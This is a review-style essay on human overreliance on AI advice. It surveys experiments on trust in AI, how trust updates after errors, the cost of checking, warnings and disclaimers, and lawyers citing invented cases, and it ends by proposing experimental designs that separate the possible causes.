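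People who believe an AI system is always right should be especially likely to give up that belief when they first see it make an error, since one error disproves "always right" but not "nearly always right". A single obvious mistake did lower trust in Rieger, Roesler and Manzey's experiments, but participants already knew that their helper was imperfect, so the experiments didn't test how an error affects a belief in infallibility.

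Trattner cites a finding by Bahner and others (2008) that people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only been told about them. This may help explain why general warnings about chatbots have so little effect on some users.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confidently wrong answers reduced trust over many later interactions. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust rose as people watched an AI perform accurately, but fell after they had trusted it and it did worse than they did. Such drops could produce algorithm aversion, since even a system that outperforms its users on average will sometimes do worse.

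Yet in a qualitative study, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their trust in language models was unchanged after they had encountered hallucinations. Another 20% reported a minor loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Those whose trust didn't change may have already expected occasional errors, so seeing one would have taught them little. Only 3% of participants expressed unrestricted trust. Some of those who lost a lot of trust had apparently not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example.

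People can also learn a system's record from a statistic, but even a good record doesn't make them accept whatever the system concludes. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector that was either 89% or 54% accurate. People followed the more accurate one more closely. But they followed its verdicts less closely when the verdicts were more confident, especially when it accused someone of lying. Loconte and colleagues think this is partly because people overestimated their own ability to detect lies, and perhaps because accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences.

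### Does trust carry over to other tasks?

Someone may come to trust a chatbot because it corrects her grammar well, then get bad travel advice from it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people carry their beliefs about an AI assistant from one task to the next. They had 240 American adults work with a simulated assistant on three tasks, in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when detecting grammatical errors, 60% when planning one-day trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures.

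Each task had ten trials, for 7,200 in all. In each trial, people chose whether to answer the question themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

People carried part of their estimate of the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate on the next was about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Suppose one person finishes the picture questions believing the AI is 85% accurate, and another finishes the grammar task believing it is 45% accurate. If both move on to planning trips, we would expect the first person's initial estimate to be 12 to 17 points higher.

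Some of this could be because some people tend to give higher estimates than others. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's next estimate, as long as the analysis left out their stated beliefs. The order of the tasks was random, so people's personalities are unlikely to explain that. Differences between the tasks might explain it, because the AI was always worst at grammar and people may have taken grammar errors as a particularly bad sign.

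Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational response, which seems too strict. Tasks performed by the same system are somewhat related, so someone who knows nothing else about its travel advice may reasonably take its skill at grammar as weak evidence. Carrying trust over can still cause overtrust when a person moves from a task the system does well to one it does badly, and undertrust when the order is reversed.

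Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but typically only about half as far as they should have. The researchers measured how firmly each person held their first estimate by asking what they would believe if the next answer were right and what they would believe if it were wrong. For example, someone might think the AI is 70% accurate and hold that belief as firmly as if she had based it on eight earlier answers. After one error, her estimate should fall by 0.7/9, or about 8 points, but people in her position would typically lower it by about 4.

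Because people learn this slowly, a short run of correct answers is less likely to persuade them that a system is infallible. People who already believe it will also take longer to change their minds.

People handed more questions to the AI when they thought it was more accurate. Among people with the same beliefs about the AI, those who were more confident in themselves handed over fewer. This fits the idea that people think "it knows better than I do" more closely than the idea that they think the system can't be wrong.

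Biswas and colleagues cite research by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. But people can, to some extent, judge an AI's reliability separately for different tasks. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, when the AI's confidence was misleading for only one type of question, people lost trust in it for that type.

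How far people generalize may depend on which questions the system gets right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses about 19,000 examples from 79 tasks of what people inferred about a model's other abilities after seeing it answer a question correctly or incorrectly. These inferences followed consistent patterns but did not match the abilities of more capable models. As a result, when mistakes had serious consequences, those models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

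Such mismatches arise partly because people expect AI to find the same things hard as they do. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports that when an AI fails a task that humans find easy, people take this as a sign of poor overall ability, although an AI can fail at easy tasks and still do well at hard ones. By the same reasoning, people who see a chatbot solve a hard mathematics problem would feel sure that it can get a simple date right, so one impressive answer could raise their estimate of its accuracy more than many ordinary ones.

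Anthis and colleagues found less support for this in their diagram experiment. Bids fell to $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and to $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a reliable difference. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more, so they may affect what people believe without much changing what they will pay.

### Where the belief should start

If people come to believe a system is infallible because of its record, their trust should start out moderate, grow with use and fall after errors they notice. The other explanations don't predict that sequence. People who have high expectations of machines, or who have come across hype about AI, should trust the system before its first answer. A fluent or humanlike answer should be about as persuasive on the first day as on the hundredth.

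Several findings are evidence against the idea that people start with moderate trust. Dzindolet's students expected a program they had never used to be 93% accurate, and the machine's advantage in Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment was largest at the beginning. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* suggests that many people may have trusted ChatGPT from the start because they stood to gain so much from it. In the Delft experiment, people already differed before they had seen the AI do a task. Their first estimates were about 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation.

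So most people's high opinion of AI probably doesn't begin with a good record, though a good record may keep it high. Under Trattner's rule, someone can start with an estimate of 93% and then raise or lower it depending on the errors they see. Colombatto and Fleming's participants could watch for mistakes, which would tend to shrink an exaggerated first impression. A chatbot user who rarely checks its answers might keep the same impression for years, or become even more certain.

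Some evidence suggests that a good record can sustain trust. In Colombatto and Fleming's last experiment, the initially better algorithm kept an advantage after it had stopped being more accurate. The ten correct suggestions that opened the mammography study may have had a similar effect, but no group skipped them, so we can't tell whether they did.

If the learning explanation is right, then among people who use the same system equally often for the same tasks, perceived accuracy should rise most in those who check its answers least or know least about the subject, because they notice the fewest errors.

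## Do people follow wrong answers without believing the system infallible?

A person can know that a system makes mistakes and still follow a wrong answer, because checking doesn't seem worth the effort or because she is distracted. This would explain why people often accept AI answers unchecked even though few tell pollsters that AI is always right.

### When is checking worth it?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a figure she needs in a spreadsheet. Looking up the right figure takes 2 minutes, and a wrong one would mean 20 minutes of rework. If she thinks 5% of such answers are wrong, accepting the figure unchecked leads to an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute of rework, less than the 2 minutes needed to check it. She saves time by not checking, even though she expects one answer in twenty to be wrong.

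In general, checking is worthwhile when

perceived error rate × loss avoided > cost of checking

The break-even error rate is the cost of checking divided by the loss avoided, which here is 2/20, or 10%. If her checks catch only half the errors, they avoid half the loss on average, so the break-even rate rises to 20%.

| Perceived error rate | Loss 20, checking costs 2 | Loss 200, checking costs 2 | Loss 20, checking costs 0.5 |
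|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Don't check | Don't check | Don't check |
| 5% | Don't check | Check | Check |
| 15% | Check | Check | Check |

Someone who thinks a system is never wrong has no reason to check, however much is at stake, as long as checking costs anything at all. So if people check more when the stakes rise or checking gets easier, they probably had some doubts already. (Higher stakes might also make them think harder about how accurate the system is.)

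The rule depends on the error rate people perceive, which may be wrong. If the chatbot is really wrong 15% of the time, the woman with the spreadsheet should be checking its answers. She would then be following wrong answers because she underestimates the error rate, even though she doesn't think the chatbot is infallible.

### Attention

The rule also assumes that people decide whether to check. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of complacency, busy operators may never make that decision, and may even look at information that contradicts the machine without taking it in.

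Skitka's students, who underrated their automated aid but were busy with a joystick, fit this account. If attention is the problem, giving people fewer things to do at once should help, but paying them more may not help much. By the time the machine makes a mistake, they may have forgotten a warning they read at the start.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to using AI as an aid while continuing to think for oneself. Their three experiments, with a total of 1,372 participants, used questions that invite a quick but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

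In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. On each question, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

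The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. A better measure is the 14.3-percentage-point fall in accuracy compared with people who had no chatbot. If the whole fall came from the 52.8% of questions on which people consulted it, the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27 of every 100 consultations (14.3/0.528). The effect is still large, but it is about a third of what the 79.8% might suggest.

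People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% against 65.3%), though well short of certain. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, as one would expect if belief mattered. But they rated their trust after the task, so the task could have influenced their ratings.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. They consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of questions and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 53.9% and 74.6% for participants without time pressure. If people follow AI to save effort, time pressure might be expected to make them follow it more, so this result is evidence against the effort explanation. The evidence is only weak, because consulting a chatbot takes time too.

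In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants could earn $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after every question whether they had been right.

| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong advice rejected, when people had consulted it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
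| Correct advice followed, when people had consulted it | 87.6% | 92.2% |

People who received rewards and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often, without becoming more suspicious of correct advice. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback. Rewards give people more reason to avoid errors, while feedback shows them that the chatbot is often wrong. At least part of the change came from greater effort, because people also did 22 points better on the question they answered without a chatbot, which a lower opinion of the chatbot can't explain.

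Even with rewards and feedback, people followed 58% of the wrong advice. Some may have stopped thinking, as "cognitive surrender" implies. Others may have thought about the question, reached the same tempting answer and taken the chatbot's agreement as confirmation.

### Reluctance to say "I don't know"

Saving effort doesn't explain well why people follow an AI when they could skip the question instead. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

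In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Since declining takes less work than asking an AI and copying its answer, people weren't simply choosing the easiest option. But wrong answers carried no penalty in these two experiments, so people had little reason to decline.

The other three experiments added stakes for some participants, who gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Answering therefore makes money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. When people were reminded of the stakes before every question, those without AI declined 41% of the questions, while those with AI declined 8%. The rates were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically (39% and 7%). People with AI were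 right less than 20% of the time in all three experiments, so they would have earned more by declining every question.

These people overtrusted the AI's answers, but they don't seem to have thought it infallible. In the only experiment that both had stakes and measured confidence, people with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, and those without it at 37.7. Under these rules, someone who is 74% sure of an answer should give it but expect to be wrong about a quarter of the time.

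People also asked for the AI's advice less often when money was at stake. Again in the version with reminders, they asked an average of 4.53 times across six questions, compared with 5.27 times when no money was at stake. The rewards did not make the AI less accurate, and the researchers did not report telling people anything new about it. Anyone who believed the AI was always right should have asked it at least as often when a correct answer was worth more.

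Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people can't have stopped declining to answer because they were sensibly relying on a reliable tool. But participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone who regularly uses such models could reasonably expect a chatbot to know about films. The experiments are good evidence that people relied on wrong answers, but weaker evidence that doing so was unreasonable.

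### Changing the effort

Changing how much work it takes to reject an answer tests the role of effort more directly. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. For each of ten tables, they marked a claim, such as that a company's emissions in 2020 were 533 tonnes, as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

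The people who had to supply a figure corrected the AI less often and missed more of its errors. The researchers assigned the extra work at random, so this is good evidence that effort affects whether people accept an answer, whatever they believe about the system. The effect was small, and Beck and colleagues call it a weak tendency.

The extra work did not make people less accurate overall. Those who had to supply a figure judged 68% of the AI's figures correctly, against 66% for the others, because they were also less likely to reject a correct figure. Perhaps some people marked a figure as wrong, looked for the right one to type in, and found that the AI had been right. If so, the requirement discouraged corrections but also made them check more carefully.

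Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task, those with more favorable views missed more of the AI's errors. Because the survey came first, the task can't have shaped these views, but other traits that go with them may explain the difference.

Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference. The bonus was worth about 7.5 pence to the average participant, or less than a penny per table. Under the checking rule, an incentive that small should hardly affect anyone, so we can't infer much from this result about whether larger stakes would.

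Many participants may have checked and still missed the error. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions, they caught only 31%. Someone who didn't understand those rules might still have missed the error even if they had thought less of AI or tried harder.

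People also follow fewer wrong answers when explanations make the mistakes more obvious, as Vasconcelos et al. (2022) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. This fits the checking rule, because the explanations made checking easier. They might also have lowered people's opinion of the AI by exposing more of its errors.

People's reliance on AI can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy or effort. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI was 85% accurate. Those in the group meant to worry about their image followed its recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the others. They replaced its answers with their own, which were right only about 25% of the time. A similar concern could also make people accept advice they doubt, for example if everyone else in the office uses the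 same tool.

### What warnings change

Warnings test the belief explanation, since telling people that a system makes mistakes should lower their opinion of its accuracy without making its answers easier to check. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which color was more common. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was always wrong about the ten pictures with one mix of colors, such as 60% dark and 40% light, and right about all the others. Afterwards, participants diagnosed 25 more pictures without the AI.

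In the first experiment, researchers told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. The other two used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What people were told | Errors while the AI was on | Errors after it was switched off |
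|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | Warning | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | Warning | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but never had AI | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning cut errors by nearly half. In the third, the same warning made no reliable difference while the AI was on, and people who received it still made eight times as many errors as people who worked alone. The difference in the third experiment was 3 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way because individuals varied so much. The true effect could therefore have been zero, or close to the effect in the second experiment.

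Most participants had a realistic view of the AI. In the third experiment, those who had noticed errors estimated that it was wrong about 20% of the time; the true rate was 16.7%. In the first experiment, the students given no figure estimated its error rate at 22%. This was the most accurate estimate of the three groups, yet these students followed the AI's wrong advice the most. On average, they did not overtrust the AI, so their errors need another explanation.

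A minority may have come closer to believing the AI infallible. In the third experiment, about 19% of the people who had the AI but no warning did not report noticing any errors. If all of them followed the AI every time, they could account for about half of the errors in their group, but Vicente and Matute do not report how these people performed. The warning reduced the share who reported no errors only to 15%, compared with a drop from 18% to 7% in the second experiment.

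Checking can't have taken much effort, because the picture was on the screen next to the AI's suggestion and people working alone rarely made a mistake. But participants earned the same amount however well they did, so a mistake lost them nothing and, under the checking rule, even a second's work wasn't worthwhile.

People kept making some of the errors after the AI was switched off, when they had no advice to copy, so those errors were neither laziness nor faith in its current answer. They had apparently learned the wrong rule from the AI and were applying it themselves. The warning may have helped, since people who had not received it made reliably more errors in this phase than people who had never had the AI, whereas those who had received it did not.

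A warning may also work for one task and fail for another. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a study in which researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the mathematical answers.

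The students' reasons support both explanations. Some said they had already trusted AI's mathematical abilities, which suggests that one sentence from a researcher did not change their minds. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the message "wasn't ignored exactly" but that competing pressures and trust in AI for certain tasks had outweighed it.

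### Disclaimers

Chatbots usually come with a disclaimer that they can make mistakes. Regular users have seen it so often that they may no longer notice it, and some may find it reassuring. In Todkar (2026), *The Transparency Trap*, 52 people rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI systems. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

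This study is weak evidence that disclaimers raise perceived accuracy instead of lowering it. They could if many people react the way one participant described, but a single comment doesn't show how people in general react. The ratings of the disclaimer's influence can't be measuring what they were supposed to measure, because people rated it at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one.

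### Answering first

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's makes them do thinking they might otherwise skip, without giving them information about how accurate the AI is. If this reduces overreliance, a mistaken belief about the AI's general accuracy is probably not the whole cause.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers in China, 218 of whom remained in the main analysis. The trainees read about classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Each participant with AI saw good advice for six situations and misleading advice for six. In one situation, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was that the pupil was not engaged and that the teacher should call on people at random.

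Trainees who recorded their own judgment before seeing the misleading advice adopted both parts of it 26% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw the advice first. Those who recorded their judgment first also chose the experts' preferred plan and reason more often, 54% against 37%. The trainees who saw the advice first were invited to reread the situation and revise their answer before submitting it, but this was not enough to undo the advice's influence.

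Answering first did not clearly make people more likely to reject good advice. When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well (65% and 66%), though the study was too small to rule out a modest drop in performance from answering first. Yan did not measure what the trainees thought of the AI or how carefully they read. Answering first may have made them notice details they would otherwise have missed, or given them a specific reason to doubt advice that conflicted with their own answer.

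Answering a question before consulting an AI doesn't always stop people from accepting its wrong answers. In Ren (2026), *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, 342 students recorded an answer to each reasoning task, and two thirds of them then discussed the task with ChatGPT. Those who had no further help accepted 62.4% of its incorrect recommendations, compared with 39.7% for those who also completed a brief reflection prompt before their final answer. ChatGPT was about equally accurate for both groups, so the prompt probably worked by making students think again, unless its wording also suggested that the AI might be wrong.

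### Lawyers who do it again

In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited cases that did not exist. According to Scientific American, he had already learned that one of his filings contained an invented precedent. He promised that it would not happen again, and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", as one justice put it. In the same week, a court sanctioned at least one other lawyer who had kept filing invented material after a warning.

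Such cases are common. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI errors, including errors by people who represent themselves. By about late May 2026 it listed more than 1,400 cases from the previous three years. Growth had seemed exponential in the autumn of 2025 but had since leveled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. If that pace has continued, the total passed 2,000 by the end of November.

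A lawyer who has just apologized for citing a case that AI invented is very unlikely to believe that AI never invents cases. If he relies on AI again, he might think the problem was limited to one tool or one unlucky question, but a belief that AI is infallible is a poor explanation for his decision.

The checking rule explains a first offense better. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and looking up a citation takes him five minutes, so each check costs $25. If an invented case would certainly bring a $5,000 fine, like the one in New Mexico, he should check if he thinks more than one citation in 200 is invented. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will notice, his expected loss from an invented case falls to $500, and he should check only if he thinks more than one citation in 20 is invented.

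But the rule has trouble explaining a second offense too. After a warning, a lawyer should expect the judge to read his citations closely and punish him more severely, so checking is well worth $25. A lawyer who still doesn't check is probably not weighing the risk sensibly. He may be overwhelmed with work, careless, or relying on someone else to have checked. Inattention and habit explain a second offense better than a belief in infallibility or a calculation does.

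Repeat offenders may also be unusual. Lawyers who started checking after a first sanction don't appear in the database a second time, so these cases can't show how often a sanction leads lawyers to start checking. The plateau doesn't show that lawyers have become more careful either, because nobody knows how many filings now involve AI.

Charlotin has also built an AI-powered tool that checks references. If lawyers file invented cases mainly because looking up each citation is tedious, a tool like that should reduce such filings more than another warning would. It would do little for a lawyer who doesn't think to use it.

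## Which experiments can tell the causes apart?

An experiment can separate two causes only when they predict different results. Suppose people accept a chatbot's answer about a tax rule without looking up the rule. They may do this because they believe machines are accurate, or because the tax authority's website is slow. If researchers make the website faster and people start looking up the rule, the slow website was at least part of the reason.

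The table gives a contrast of this kind for each of the seven candidate causes.

| Cause | What to vary | What should change | What should not | Rival that predicts otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | Whether identical answers carry an AI's or a person's name | Perceived accuracy, from the first answer on | The effect of good or bad wording | Track record: no gap at the first answer |
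| Hype | Whether people see an advertisement for the system days earlier | Perceived accuracy of that system before use | Perceived accuracy of human advisers | Prior expectation: equally high estimates with or without the advertisement |
| Humanlike design | A plain or humanlike manner, with the same answers | Perceived accuracy, which should rise | Perceived accuracy when people know the adviser is a person | Machine heuristic: perceived accuracy falls |
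| Authority | Expert or novice standing, for both AI and human advisers | Perceived accuracy and reliance, for both | Any gap between an AI and a person of equal standing, which should stay near zero | Prior expectation: the AI leads at either standing |
| Wording | An assured or hedged version of the same answer | Perceived accuracy of that answer | The size of the effect under an AI or a human label | Prior expectation: the label matters and the wording doesn't |
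| Track record | How many correct answers people see first | Perceived accuracy, which should grow with each one | Estimates made before the first answer | Prior expectation: estimates start high |
| Cost of checking | How long it takes to open the source | How often people check, and so overreliance | Perceived accuracy | Infallibility belief: people don't check even when it is easy |

The results that should *not* change help catch false positives. If an advertisement for a chatbot also raised people's estimates of how accurate accountants are, it probably just put them in a generous mood.

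More than one cause can affect the same person, so a successful contrast shows that a cause contributes but does not rule out the others.

### Swapping the labels

A label-swap experiment tests whether people respond to an answer or to its supposed source:

1. The researchers prepare a set of answers and score them, so they know which are wrong.
2. They attribute each answer to an AI for a random half of the participants and to a person for the other half.
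3. Participants estimate how likely each answer is to be correct, then decide whether to accept it.
4. At the end, participants say who they thought had written the answers.

Both groups read the same words, so any difference beyond chance comes from the label. Colombatto and Fleming used a version of this design in which a robot and a person behaved identically, and found that people attributed more confidence to the robot.

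Without swapping the labels, researchers can easily mistake the effect of style for the effect of the source. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, presented the same facts, figures and recommendation in three styles. One was neutral and analytical like an AI's, one was structured like a financial planner's, and one was chatty like a post in an online forum. The 285 participants saw the advice with the matching label, a wrong label or no label.

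The planner's style scored higher than the AI's on eight of ten ratings even without a label. A researcher who had compared real AI advice with a real planner's would probably have concluded that people distrust AI, when much of the difference came from how the advice was written. An "expert" label also raised the rated quality of the AI-style advice by 0.47 standard deviations compared with no label, though Kapadia and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive. They asked about quality, trust and intentions, so their experiment didn't measure what share of the advice people thought was correct.

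With three sources of advice (AI, expert and forum), each style has two wrong labels, and a researcher has to use both. Otherwise the effect of a wrong label could simply be the effect of the word "expert". *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a scheme in which AI-style advice carries the forum's label in one task and the expert's in the other, while a second group of participants gets the reverse order.

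Labels also have no effect on people who miss them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), only 67.3% of participants shown a label crediting an AI and a human, in that order, could later identify it. The main result held among the 415 participants who identified their label correctly. They rated fallacious arguments as more logical under a human label (3.35) than under an AI label (2.48) or in the control group (2.35), the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts. But because some labels are harder to notice, dropping people who missed theirs can make the groups differ in attentiveness. Reporting the result for all participants as well is safer.

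Swapping labels usually means lying to participants, and people who suspect a lie may ignore the label. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggests avoiding this by selecting human advisers whose recommendations happen to match the AI's. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) did something similar with records of success and failure. They collected stock predictions from language models and people, along with simulated dice rolls, and looked for the same sequences of eight outcomes in each. They could then show 900 people identical records from an AI, a human or dice without inventing any.

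Including dice as a third comparison helps because a difference in how people judge an AI and a person is ambiguous. If they expect more from the AI, they may think well of the AI or badly of the person. In the experiment by Herold and colleagues, people saw 24 track records and decided each time whether to count on the next outcome being a success. A better record increased their willingness to do so most when it belonged to a person, less when it belonged to an AI, and least when it came from dice.

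Labeling advice as AI or human does not always change how much people rely on it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* re-plots data from experiments with more than 1,100 people, reported in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), and finds that participants revised their answers by similar amounts whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

### Own answer first, advice second

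When researchers ask for a person's own answer before showing her the advice, they can see whether the advice changed it. Her first answer, the advice and her final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis explain that some measures count only the four in which exactly one of her first answer and the advice is right.

Suppose someone answers twenty questions and then sees advice on each. On ten of them her answer is wrong and the advice is right, and on the other ten her answer is right and the advice is wrong. If she switches to the correct advice eight times and to the wrong advice seven times, she is following it almost regardless of its quality. If she switches to the correct advice eight times and to the wrong advice twice, she can mostly tell good advice from bad. Her overall rate of switching, 75% in the first case and 50% in the second,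 would not show this by itself.

The drawback is that answering first changes how people treat the advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had people judge whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, participants answered first and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their answer. Even when the advice was correct, people followed it less often than when it appeared beside the photographs from the start.

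An experiment in which people answer before seeing the advice may therefore underestimate how much they rely on a chatbot in ordinary use, where they usually ask before they have thought of an answer. Researchers could measure the difference by adding a second group that sees the advice immediately. Alternatively, they can collect people's own answers in an earlier session.

### Separating automation bias from anchoring

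Someone may move toward an AI's answer because of what she thinks of AI, or because any number she saw would have pulled her estimate toward it, an effect called anchoring. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both in 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue pictures. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each session, half the pictures came with a ten-second countdown.

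To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25%, the minimum share of tumor cells that a common genetic test requires. They counted the cases in which an expert had been on the correct side of the threshold and moved to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate that was on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct side.

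The 7% probably understates how often experts gave in to wrong advice. The 560 estimates include pictures on which experts couldn't have made this error, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

To measure anchoring, the researchers looked at how far people moved toward the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 10/40, or 0.25. If the true figure is 15%, she has crossed the threshold, so she counts toward the 7%. An expert who goes from 40% to 70% after seeing 80% has given the advice a weight of 0.75, but hasn't crossed the threshold. A small change in an estimate can therefore count as automation bias when a larger one doesn't.

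In a regression across all the estimates, the experts' first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's predictions had a weight of 0.44. With the countdown, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the AI's weight as anchoring.

But giving advice a weight of 0.44 can be sensible. If two independent estimates are equally good, averaging them is best, and without the countdown, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had the AI. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes this objection to an earlier study in which researchers told people that an AI was 85% accurate and then called it bias when they followed its advice.

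As Collins points out, the classic demonstration of anchoring used a number that carried no information. Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The average answers were 25% and 45%, respectively. The 55-point gap between the wheel's numbers had produced a 20-point gap between the answers, 36% as large. The task was very different from the pathologists', but the result shows that a number can strongly influence people's answers even when they have no faith in its source.

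A second problem with the weight of 0.44 is that experts who ignored the AI could still have seemed to move toward it. If an expert underestimates a picture the first time, her second estimate will tend to be higher and closer to the truth, and so will the prediction of any reasonably good AI. Suppose the experts and the AI made independent errors of the same size, and these were small compared with the differences between pictures. The regression would then give the AI a weight of almost 0.5 even if nobody had looked at its predictions. Experts presumably repeat some of their own errors, which would lower that figure, but we can't tell by how much because no group in the study estimated the pictures twice without AI.

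Four randomly assigned groups could separate these effects. Everyone would give a first estimate and then see the same number with a different explanation, or no number at all. The weights here are invented:

| What people see before the second estimate | Weight given to the number | What the increase over the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | (Movement that happens anyway) |
| The number, apparently from a wheel | 0.20 | Anchoring on any number: 0.10 |
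| The number, from a colleague | 0.35 | Taking advice from anyone: 0.15 |
| The number, from an AI | 0.45 | Something specific to AI: 0.10 |

For the group that sees nothing, the researchers would calculate how far it moved toward the number the others saw. With these results, less than a quarter of the total weight of 0.45 would be due to the adviser being an AI.

Shu (2018), in *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias*, ran part of this comparison. The 1,045 participants who received predictions about job applicants were told in some cases that an expert had made them and in others that a statistical formula had. People followed the predictions equally closely whichever source they were told, although they followed more precise predictions more closely. This suggests the last step in the table could be close to zero for some tasks, at least when the alternative to a machine is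 an expert.

### Measuring belief, checking and reliance separately

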